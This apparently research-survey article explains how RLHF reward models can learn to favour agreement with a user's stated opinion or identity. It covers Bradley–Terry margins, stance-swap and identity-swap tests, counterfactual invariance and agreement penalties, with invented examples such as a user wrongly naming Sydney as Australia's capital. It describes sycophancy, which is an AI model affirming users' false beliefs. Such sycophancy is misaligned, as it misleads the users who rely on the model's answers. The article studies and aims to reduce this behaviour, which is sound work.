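# Training reward models to ignore the user's stated opinion and identity

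## Reward models, sycophancy and the stance swap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Finally, they train the assistant, called the policy in this step, to produce responses that score highly.

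The reward model stands in for human judges and can learn their biases, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. One proposed remedy is to reverse or delete the user's opinion in the prompt and train the reward model to give the same answers the same scores as before. Whether this can work depends on how a reward model arrives at its scores.

### From preference pairs to scores

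The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one marked chosen ($y_c$) and one marked rejected ($y_r$). Nobody writes down a score, so the model has to infer scores from comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p = e^r$ turns strengths into scores that can take any value, and the probability becomes

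$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The margin is the difference between the two scores. At a margin of 0, the model gives the chosen response a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. At a margin of −2, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The scores typically come from a language model with one small added layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

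The loss depends only on the margin, the difference between two responses' scores under the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score under one prompt doesn't change the loss. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that scores under different prompts need not share a scale. If a response scores 3 under one prompt and 5 under a slightly altered one, we can't infer anything about bias from that alone. A comparison across two versions of a prompt therefore has to use margins.

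### What optimisation does with the score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the final training step as a trade-off. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high expected reward without straying far from the policy it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

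Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney". The starting policy answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, and the reward model scores "Sydney" one point higher. With $\beta = 2$, the odds of "Sydney" rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the policy gives the wrong answer 65% of the time. If the starting policy had said "Sydney" only once in 10,000 answers, the same reward gap would have raised that to about 7 in 10,000. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a biased reward does little where the starting policy already gives one answer almost every time.

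Developers can also use the score in best-of-N sampling, where they draw N responses and keep the highest-scoring one. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of responses to one prompt and standardises their rewards within that group. Demir and colleagues note that this cancels any shift that applies equally to all responses to the prompt but preserves a preference among them. The same holds for best-of-N and for the exact solution above. The user's stance therefore affects the policy if it changes the margin between responses.

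### Sycophancy, and how it gets into the score

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. The stance is the position the user's message reveals, whether stated outright or implied by the phrasing, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) earlier defined sycophancy more broadly, as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which includes flattery.

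Agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right, as when they say that Australia's capital is Canberra. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as appropriate for models to revise their answers as information arrives, and describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion too much weight.

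If raters favour agreement, the reward model can learn to favour it too. When the user holds a false belief, the model can learn how to rank agreement against correction only from pairs that contain one response of each kind. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are plentiful, the learned reward margin on such a pair equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. For example, if 60% of raters pick "Sydney" after the user has wrongly said Sydney, the reward model learns a margin of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of "Sydney".

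Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds determines the overall direction, which can differ from the direction most pairs favour. For example, three pairs on which raters favour agreement 60 to 40 contribute about +1.2 in total, while a single pair on which they favour correction 95 to 5 contributes −2.9. The learned reward then favours correction on average, although raters favoured agreement on most pairs.

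Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue does not remove the bias. Raters may favour the agreeable answer for both the climate sceptic and the climate activist, and the reward model then learns to favour agreement even though the dataset looks balanced. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses.

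Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the better predictors of which response people preferred, and that preference models, too, sometimes chose well-written sycophantic answers over correct ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues more recently measured a more modest preference for agreement in three public datasets. They calculated the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from actual users) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate, but there were large exceptions. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the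 more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. A language model did the grading, and it matched the human majority on 92% of a validation set.

These figures weaken the explanation that annotators simply like flattery. But a reward model can still learn the wrong rule from well-judged data, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe. If most users who suggest an answer are right, then "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the user's answer" fit nearly every pair equally well, so the loss is nearly the same for both. A pair in which the user's suggestion changes but the better answer doesn't would distinguish the two rules.

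### The stance swap

In the Australian example, the two responses, "Canberra" and "Sydney", stay fixed while the prompt changes. The original prompt ends "I think it's Sydney". One stance swap flips this to "I think it's Canberra", and another removes it, leaving only the question.

The responses do not change by a letter, yet "Sydney" agrees with the user under the original prompt and contradicts them under the flipped one. Agreement is a relation between prompt and response. Changing the prompt therefore changes which response is the agreeable one while its length, tone and truth stay put. A reward model that ignores the stance should keep the same margin throughout (the exact definitions need more care than that). Here are the margins of "Canberra" over "Sydney" for four invented reward models:

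| Reward model | "I think it's Sydney" | No opinion | "I think it's Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stance | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Leans towards the user's answer | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Has the fact wrong, ignores the stance | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shrinks the margin after any opinion | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

Someone who tests only the original prompt cannot tell the leaning model from the misinformed one, since both prefer "Sydney" by a point. Deleting or flipping the user's opinion separates them. In the bottom row, the margin is +0.5 whether the user is right or wrong, and +2 when the opinion is deleted. Someone who only deletes the opinion could mistake this for deference to the user's error, while someone who only flips it will see +0.5 twice and conclude that the opinion has no effect.

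Flipping the user's opinion isolates the effect of its direction, because both prompts contain an opinion of the same form in the same place and only its content differs. Flipping also works where no correct answer exists. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested an 8-billion-parameter assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on opposite sides of 25 topics. The assistant agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which would look like sycophancy in a one-sided test. It rejected the reverse claim at a similar rate, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats against dogs, or tea against coffee, it agreed with whichever side the user took. Removing the opinion could not have shown this with Buchan's prompts, because they ended by asking whether the model agreed, and there would have been nothing left to agree with.

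Removing the user's opinion from the prompt shows how the assistant answers without it. An assistant that still says "Sydney" has made an ordinary error. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 assistants 42,000 factual questions with no user opinion, a correct one and an incorrect one. They define the sycophancy rate as the share of correct no-opinion answers that become wrong when the user suggests a wrong one. Larger models abandoned right answers less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user's suggestion was also wrong. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies removal to longer exchanges by replaying the same dialogue with the user's line of pressure deleted.

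Removing the user's opinion changes more than the stance, since the prompt also gets shorter and loses a first-person remark. Flipping the opinion misses any effect common to both opinions, because that effect cancels. The sycophancy score in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) has this weakness because it is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a model gives an answer when nudged towards it and how often it does so when nudged away, with no neutral prompt in the formula. The Buchan, Seo and SWAY experiments all concern assistants, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model's margins.

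### Opinions, suggested answers and identities

The Australian example is a suggested-answer swap. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same template to reward models. The user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is…", then one candidate response gives that answer and the other gives a different one.

In an opinion swap, the user evaluates something. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on an argument, adding either "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument" to the request. They compared these comments with the ones assistants gave when the user expressed no preference. The argument, and therefore its quality, was the same each time.

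An identity swap changes who the user is, or who the prompt is about. "I'm a woman and I want to dispute a phone bill" becomes "I'm a man and I want to dispute a phone bill". The user's position on the bill stays the same, so a reward model that ignores opinions can still fail by scoring responses differently after the swap. Identity swaps also need more caution, because gender matters for some medical questions, though hardly for phone bills. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. They train for invariance only on the pairs where the difference has no such effect.

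Real messages mix identity and opinion, as in "I am an expert in this area. I think the answer is X." In tests by Seo and colleagues, varying the claimed expertise changed accuracy by at most 0.02. The phrasing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy under wrong suggestions to 0.28, which is 0.29 below accuracy on the question alone. Training data that swap only "I think" sentences would leave out the phrasing with the largest effect in that study.

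The swap must leave the evidence in the prompt unchanged. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes pressure independence, meaning that a policy behaves as it would have without the user's assertion of authority, from responsiveness to the evidence in the context. A policy that ignores everything it reads is pressure independent but unresponsive to evidence. "I think it's Sydney" is an assertion with no evidence behind it. If the user had pasted in an encyclopaedia entry to support the claim, deleting the entry along with the opinion would teach the reward model to disregard sources.

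### Changing the prompt and editing the response

All of the swaps above change the prompt and hold the responses fixed. Many studies described as counterfactual instead keep the prompt and rewrite the response, for instance by making it longer or adding a compliment. One experiment that Demir and colleagues cite found that reward models change their preferences when "I am a woman." is placed at the front of otherwise identical responses. Because that sentence is part of the response and the user's identity stays the same, the experiment tests how reward models treat a phrase in an answer.

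A reward model can pass a stance swap and fail a response edit, or the reverse. For example, a model might add a point to any response that opens with "You're right", whatever the user said. Its margin for "It's Canberra" over "You're right, it's Sydney" would be a point too low under every version of the prompt, so only editing the response, not swapping the stance, would reveal the bonus. The leaning model in the table fails the stance swap, but it may give no bonus for the phrase, in which case it would pass the response edits.

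Changing the prompt sometimes requires changing the response too. For example, "You're right, it's Sydney" makes no sense as a reply to "I think it's Canberra". Demir and colleagues face the same problem with identity. They use fixed rules to turn "The female patient should schedule a follow-up" into its male counterpart before scoring it with the male prompt. The short answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" avoid this problem because neither refers to the user. When a longer response does refer to the user, the experimenter changes both inputs to the reward model, and either change could cause a shift in the margin.

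## What it means for a reward model to ignore the user's stance

The usual definition of sycophancy is causal, as Bhalla and Gligorić point out. An answer is sycophantic if the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently had the user expressed another stance. Counterfactual invariance means that the user's stance has no such effect. Most of the theory of counterfactual invariance comes from work on fairness and text classification, and needs some adjustment to fit reward models.

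### The definition and its forerunner

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a prediction about a person fair if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Take a person with observed attributes $x$ and group $a$, and write $\hat Y_{a'}$ for the prediction that would have resulted had the group been $a'$. For every other group $a'$ and every outcome $y$, they require

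$$P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

Both sides condition on the person as they actually are. To evaluate the left-hand side, one infers the person's unobserved background factors from what is known about the person, sets the group to $a'$, and recomputes everything the group influences, including the prediction.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, people of that race pay more, even though the insurer never looks at race. Hiding an attribute from a predictor therefore doesn't remove its influence when other inputs correlate with it. Similarly, deleting "I think it's Sydney" before scoring doesn't hide the user's stance if the wording of the question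 also reveals it.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extended the idea to any feature $Z$ that should not affect a prediction. Let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen had $Z$ been $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that this is equivalent to the fairness definition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply it to reward models by letting the input be the prompt and response together.

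If a user had held the other opinion, more than the stated opinion might have changed. Someone who believed that Australia's capital was Canberra might have phrased the question differently, or not asked it. A stance swap changes only the opinion and keeps every other word. Veitch and colleagues treat such edits as particular realisations of the counterfactual pair, so passing a swap test is direct evidence only about the edits tested, and indirect evidence about other ways of expressing the same opinion.

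### The part of the input that the stance does not cause

Veitch and colleagues write $X_Z^\perp$ for the part of the input that $Z$ does not causally influence. They show that, for discrete $Z$, a predictor is invariant to $Z$ exactly when it depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. Suppose we want to predict from a product review how many readers will find it helpful, while ignoring whether the review is positive ($Z$). The review's topic may belong to $X_Z^\perp$, but its length may not, because an enthusiastic reviewer might write more. In that case, an invariant predictor can't use length, even though readers do find detailed reviews more helpful.

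In the Australian example, $X_Z^\perp$ includes whether each response is true but not whether it agrees with the user. An invariant reward model can therefore score responses on their truth but not on their agreement.

Ignoring the user's stance can make a reward model less accurate, because the stance is sometimes evidence of which answer is correct. Suppose a reward model can't tell which of two cities is a country's capital, and its users are right 80% of the time. If it favours the user's answer, it ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time. If it ignores the user's answer, it can only guess. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant predictor excludes some information even when that information is useful everywhere.

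Ignoring the user's stance helps when the users change. Veitch and colleagues prove, for several causal structures, that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor when only the spurious association between $Z$ and the label shifts. They also trained classifiers to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, using data in which positive sentiment was associated with low helpfulness. An ordinary classifier fell below chance on test data where this association was strongly reversed. A reward model that learned to favor agreement with users because they were usually right in its training data could fail in the same way when users are usually wrong.

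Fawkes and Evans show that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions invariant to $Z$ are those that use nothing $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences everything, only constant functions are invariant. In ordinary chat data, the user's stance shapes the rest of the message and the responses that assistants wrote to it, so strict invariance could leave a reward model with almost nothing to base its scores on. A stance swap avoids this problem because the experimenter holds the responses and the rest of the message fixed. But a reward model that gives every response the same score passes any swap test, so invariance is worth having only in a reward model that also ranks answers well.

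### Independent overall, or within each label

An ordinary dataset contains each conversation once, with one user opinion. Without copies in which that opinion is swapped, researchers have to look for invariance indirectly, by checking whether the score is statistically independent of $Z$. Veitch and colleagues show that the kind of independence to expect depends on the direction of causation.

Helpfulness votes come after the text, because readers read a review and then vote. If a common cause links sentiment to votes, the part of the text that sentiment doesn't influence is still independent of sentiment, so an invariant score should be independent of sentiment overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$. Star ratings come before the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes the review to explain it. If comedies get better ratings than horror films, even an invariant score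 will be higher for comedies on average, because it correctly reflects the ratings. It should be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. This conditional version also applies to helpfulness votes if their association with sentiment is purely spurious and arose from the way reviews entered the dataset. The two conditions are known in the fairness literature as demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively, and they generally conflict.

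Raters read the responses before they choose, so in preference data, as with the helpfulness votes, the text influences the label. Wang and colleagues draw their causal graph this way and add an arrow from the spurious feature to the rater's choice. From this graph they derive that the reward should be independent of the spurious feature across all responses. They also test a version that requires independence separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones.

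For agreement, either choice can penalise a reward model that has no bias. Let $Z$ record whether a response agrees with the user. As an invented example, suppose that users are right 80% of the time and that each pair contains the user's answer and one alternative, exactly one of them correct. If the reward model gives 2 points to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, responses that agree with the user average 1.6 and those that disagree average 0.4. Forcing those averages to be equal would make the reward model undervalue correct answers. Veitch and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, which discards more information than it should when $X_Z^\perp$ is itself correlated with $Z$.

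Comparing agreeing and disagreeing responses that received the same rater verdict can also fail. Suppose half of all responses are good, whether or not they agree with the user, and raters approve any response that is good or agrees. An unbiased reward model gives good responses an average of 2 and bad ones an average of 0. Approved responses that disagree are all good, so they average 2, while only half of the approved responses that agree are good, so they average 1. The reward model therefore appears biased against agreement. Comparing within correct and within incorrect answers would avoid both problems, but it requires knowing which answers are correct. Swapped data can also avoid them, because if each response appears equally often under both opinions, correct answers agree with the user exactly half the time.

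### Why independence is not enough

A reward model's scores can be statistically independent of the user's opinion even when changing that opinion changes the score of every response. For example, a reward model might give 3 points for agreeing with the user and 0 otherwise on a question with no correct answer, such as whether cats or dogs are better. If the user prefers cats, "cats" scores 3 and "dogs" scores 0, and the scores are reversed if the user prefers dogs. Either way, half the responses score 3 and half score 0, so the distribution of scores is the same.

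Fawkes and Evans use the same construction with two fair coins and an outcome that records whether they differ. The outcome is independent of the first coin, but turning that coin over always changes the outcome. They also prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if $Z$ changed, even when the prediction can take only two values. Among the discrete models that satisfy the conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would almost never be invariant.

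Independence is therefore necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own condition. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is less careful. It formally defines "causal invariance" as independence between the reward and the non-causal features, but explains it as the reward being insensitive to those features. The cats-and-dogs reward is independent of the user's opinion but still sensitive to it. The paper's method does more than enforce independence, since its scoring layer reads only an internal representation meant to hold the causal features. Whether that representation excludes the non-causal features still depends on training.

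Penalties for dependence can nonetheless help in practice. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial cue in product reviews and measured how often reversing it flipped the predicted label. The label flipped in 1.4% of cases with the penalty that matched the causal direction, compared with 2.8% for the best classifier trained with the mismatched penalty. On natural reviews where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to edits. They note that training directly on counterfactual pairs avoids the gap between independence and invariance, but such pairs are often hard to write and a model may not generalise from them.

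### Scores, margins and rankings

Suppose $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of a prompt that differ only in the user's stance. "Ignoring the stance" could mean any of three things:

- Equal scores: $r(x,y) = r(x',y)$ for every response.
- Equal margins: $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = r(x',y_1) - r(x',y_2)$ for every pair of responses.
- Equal rankings: the better-scoring response is the same under both prompts.

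Equal scores imply equal margins, and equal margins imply equal rankings, but neither converse holds. The leaning reward model from the Australian example shows how these conditions differ. Suppose "Canberra" has a quality of 2, "Sydney" has a quality of 0, and agreement with the user adds 3.

| Prompt | Score of "Canberra" | Score of "Sydney" | Margin for "Canberra" | Chance that "Canberra" wins |
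|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's Sydney" | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| No opinion | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| "I think it's Canberra" | 5 | 0 | +5 | 99% |
| "I think it's Canberra", 10 added to every score | 15 | 10 | +5 | 99% |

Flipping the user's opinion lowers the score of "Sydney" by 3 points and raises that of "Canberra" by 3, so the margin moves by 6 points, twice the bonus for agreement. If the bonus is the same size for both answers, the two margins can be used to separate it from quality. Their average, +2, is the difference in quality, and half the distance between them, 3, is the bonus. The average score of the two responses is 2.5 under both opinions, so comparing only average scores across the swap would not detect the bonus.

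The last row badly fails the equal-scores test, but adding a constant to every score under one prompt changes neither the training loss nor, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows, the optimal policy. Preference data therefore cannot determine whether a reward model gives equal scores across a swap, though they can determine margins if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and each prompt has enough comparisons.

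Developers can fix the constant by convention. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, so that the scores of several reward models can be combined. If the scores sum to exactly zero under both prompts, the margins for that pair are equal exactly when the scores are equal. But the convention adds no evidence about the user's influence. Raters could add some by comparing responses across prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to responses under one prompt. In a stance swap, though, a rater would have to judge whether "Canberra" is a better reply to someone who said Sydney than to someone who said Canberra. It is hard to see what a good answer would be, and training the policy doesn't require that comparison.

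The same issue arises in real reward models when the identity mentioned in the prompt is swapped. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork, a public reward model, scores the same response higher when the prompt mentions a white or male person. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a given prompt could explain this increase. But the increase was larger for responses that the policy had produced under those prompts, which a constant can't explain because it would raise all scores equally.

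Requiring only that the rankings be equal is too weak. If agreement added 1 point instead of 3, the margins would be +1 and +3. "Canberra" would win under both opinions, so a test that counts wins would not detect the difference. Yet with an optimisation strength of $\beta = 2$, training would multiply the odds of "Canberra" by about 7 under one opinion and about 400 under the other. The same 1-point bonus would also reverse the ranking of two answers whose quality differed by only half a point. Equal margins are a better target because preference data determine margins and this kind of training uses them. Veitch and colleagues' definition applies here if the invariant quantity is the margin between two fixed responses.

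### When a biased reward makes the policy more sycophantic

A margin that favours agreement doesn't by itself tell us how far the policy will move. Shapira and colleagues derive this for the idealised training objective given earlier, whose exact solution is written $\pi_\beta$ here. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the probability of endorsing it is exactly

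$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

Sycophancy rises if agreement and exponentiated reward are positively correlated among the responses that the starting policy gives.

When $\beta$ is small, the change is approximately $\beta$ times the covariance between $A$ and the reward. That covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses, where $p$ is the initial probability of agreement. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy therefore rises on a prompt when agreeing responses have the higher average reward (the mean-gap condition). For example, if the starting policy says "Sydney" 20% of the time and "Sydney" scores one point more than "Canberra", the covariance is 0.16. At $\beta = 0.1$,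 the approximate rise is 1.6 percentage points and the exact rise is 1.65.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is stronger. Suppose every correction scores 2, while 90% of agreeing responses score 1 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing responses have the lower average, 1.4, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. But under stronger optimisation, above a $\beta$ of roughly 0.5, the few agreeing responses that score 5 dominate and sycophancy rises. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal, which an audit that reports only mean margins could miss.

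They derive a similar formula for best-of-N sampling, which replaces $e^{\beta r}$ with each response's quantile in the reward ranking, raised to the power $N-1$. Only the ranking matters in this case, so a small bonus for agreeing with the user has no effect unless it moves a response past another one.

Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, scored them with public reward models and centred the scores within the prompt to remove the per-prompt constant. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which supports the predicted direction. The result doesn't establish why agreement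 scored higher on a given prompt, because a reward model that is wrong about the fact would produce the same gap.

### A penalty on agreement compared with invariance

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that endorse the user's false belief no more often than the starting policy did, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. Developers would obtain it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda(x)A(x,y)$ from the reward on prompts where the user is wrong, with

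$$\lambda^\star(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0]}\right\}.$$

The expectations are taken over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting responses. When the user says Australia's capital is Sydney, "Sydney" scores 3 and "Canberra" scores 2, so the penalty is 1. Subtracting it from the score for "Sydney" leaves both answers at 2, so training doesn't change how often the policy says "Sydney".

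An invariant reward model would remove the entire 3-point bonus and restore the margin of +2. If the policy began at 80% "Canberra", training with $\beta = 2$ would raise that to 99.5%, whereas the agreement penalty would keep it at 80%. The penalty keeps training from increasing sycophancy, while invariance lets the reward model's preference for the correct answer reduce it.

When the user says Canberra, the penalty doesn't apply and the margin stays at +5, whereas invariance would lower it to +2. The penalty does better when the reward model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital. The model then prefers "Sydney" whatever the user says, so it is already invariant and stance-swap training would not correct the error. The penalty would still cancel that preference whenever the user also said Sydney.

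The two remedies also require different information. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector of agreement that stays reliable while the policy is optimised against it. Shapira and colleagues doubt that such detectors are robust, since users often imply their stance and a response can endorse it softly. They consider a separate coefficient for every prompt impractical and suggest one shared value for all false-belief prompts. They derived these corrections but did not train a policy on them. A swap needs no detector when the reward model is in use, but someone has to write edits that change the user's stance without changing the evidence.

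### Whether preference data can reveal the bias without swaps

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) study when the legitimate grounds for a preference can be recovered from data with no counterfactual pairs. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response, and that some of these variables depend on a spurious attribute, such as length, while the rest are independent of it. They prove that the independent variables can be recovered up to an invertible transformation if the attribute, or a stand-in for it, is recorded and influences the spurious variables strongly enough. The recovered variables contain exactly the same information as the originals, so a reward model that uses only these has no access to the spurious ones.

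Sycophancy doesn't fit the assumptions well. If the recorded attribute is agreement and users are mostly right, correctness is correlated with agreement and is therefore treated as one of the variables to discard. If the attribute is the user's opinion, the cats-and-dogs example violates the theorem's main condition. Any event that involves the spurious variables must change in probability when the attribute changes, but the probability that the response agrees with the user is one half under either opinion.

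Another theorem from Ng and colleagues needs no record of the spurious attribute but requires several raters, each of whom judges by a linear combination of some of the hidden variables. The method can then recover the variables that all raters use. These are the legitimate ones if every rater uses every legitimate variable and no spurious variable influences all the raters. If every rater gives some credit for agreement with the user, even in different amounts, the method will treat agreement as a shared human value. A single rater who gives it no credit would prevent this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured averages for whole datasets, which don't show whether such raters exist.

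*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs. If the person misperceives payoffs in a fixed way, an unbiased person facing different payoffs would make exactly the same sequence of choices, and no method based on choices alone can reliably tell the two apart. Forcing a run of failures exposes a person whose confirmation bias grows with their confidence, but it may not expose a fixed misperception. None of these theorems concerns reward models or invariance to a prompt, so they neither support nor limit stance swaps. They are at most an analogy for the leaning and misinformed reward models, which a test of the original prompt alone cannot tell apart.

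## Building stance-swapped preference data and training on it

A developer starts from an ordinary preference pair, such as the Australian example, where "Canberra" is marked as chosen and "Sydney" as rejected. The developer finds the words that express the user's stance, writes one copy of the prompt with the stance reversed and another with it deleted, and checks that nothing else relevant to the answer has changed. If a response refers to the user's opinion, the developer edits it to fit the new prompt. The developer then labels each copy and trains the reward model on the originals and copies together.

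| Prompt ends with | Chosen | Rejected | Response that agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's Sydney" (original) | Canberra | Sydney | Rejected |
| "I think it's Canberra" (reversed) | Canberra | Sydney | Chosen |
| No opinion (neutral) | Canberra | Sydney | Neither |

Labeling is the easiest step to get wrong. Copying the label from the original pair can produce a reward model that ignores the user's stance but scores the false answer higher.

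### Templates that separate truth from opinion

The approach comes from work that trained assistants directly, without a reward model. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on the right answers to prompts in which the truth of a claim is independent of the user's view of it.

The claims come from 17 public text-classification datasets. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, then "'This movie is great' is positive sentiment" is a true claim, and adding "not" makes it false. A fixed template then introduces the user as a professor with a PhD in linguistics and a random name, age and university. The user agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks whether the model agrees, and the target answer follows the dataset's label.

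Wei and colleagues also filtered the claims by deleting the user's opinion from 100,000 examples and dropping those that the model then answered wrongly. They reasoned that claims a model can't correctly classify as true or false can't teach it that truth is independent of opinion, and may instead teach it to answer at random.

After this training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on political, philosophical and research questions with no correct answer. A second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them in both cases, although the training data contained no arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues skipped the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model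 behaved erratically.

The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum, so its answers did not depend on the user's opinion but were still wrong. The tests left out true sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion. Every user in the arithmetic test was therefore wrong, and a model that had learned only to contradict the user would have scored perfectly.

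### Varying how the user expresses the stance

A reward model trained on one template may learn to ignore only that template. Bhalla and Gligorić offer more varied wordings in SWAY. They change how certain the user sounds ("Maybe it's A", "It's probably A", "It's certainly A") and the grammatical form, using a plain statement, a statement with a tag ("isn't it?"), an imperative ("Consider that it's certainly A") or a question ("Isn't it probably A?"). Each wording has a counterpart that differs by a "not", which makes 24 in all. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

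With $+$ for a reference answer and $P$ for how often the model gives it, the SWAY score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(+\mid \text{nudged towards } +) + \tau}{P(+\mid \text{nudged away from } +) + \tau}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the direction of the opinion makes no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the model gives the reference answer twice as often when nudged towards it.

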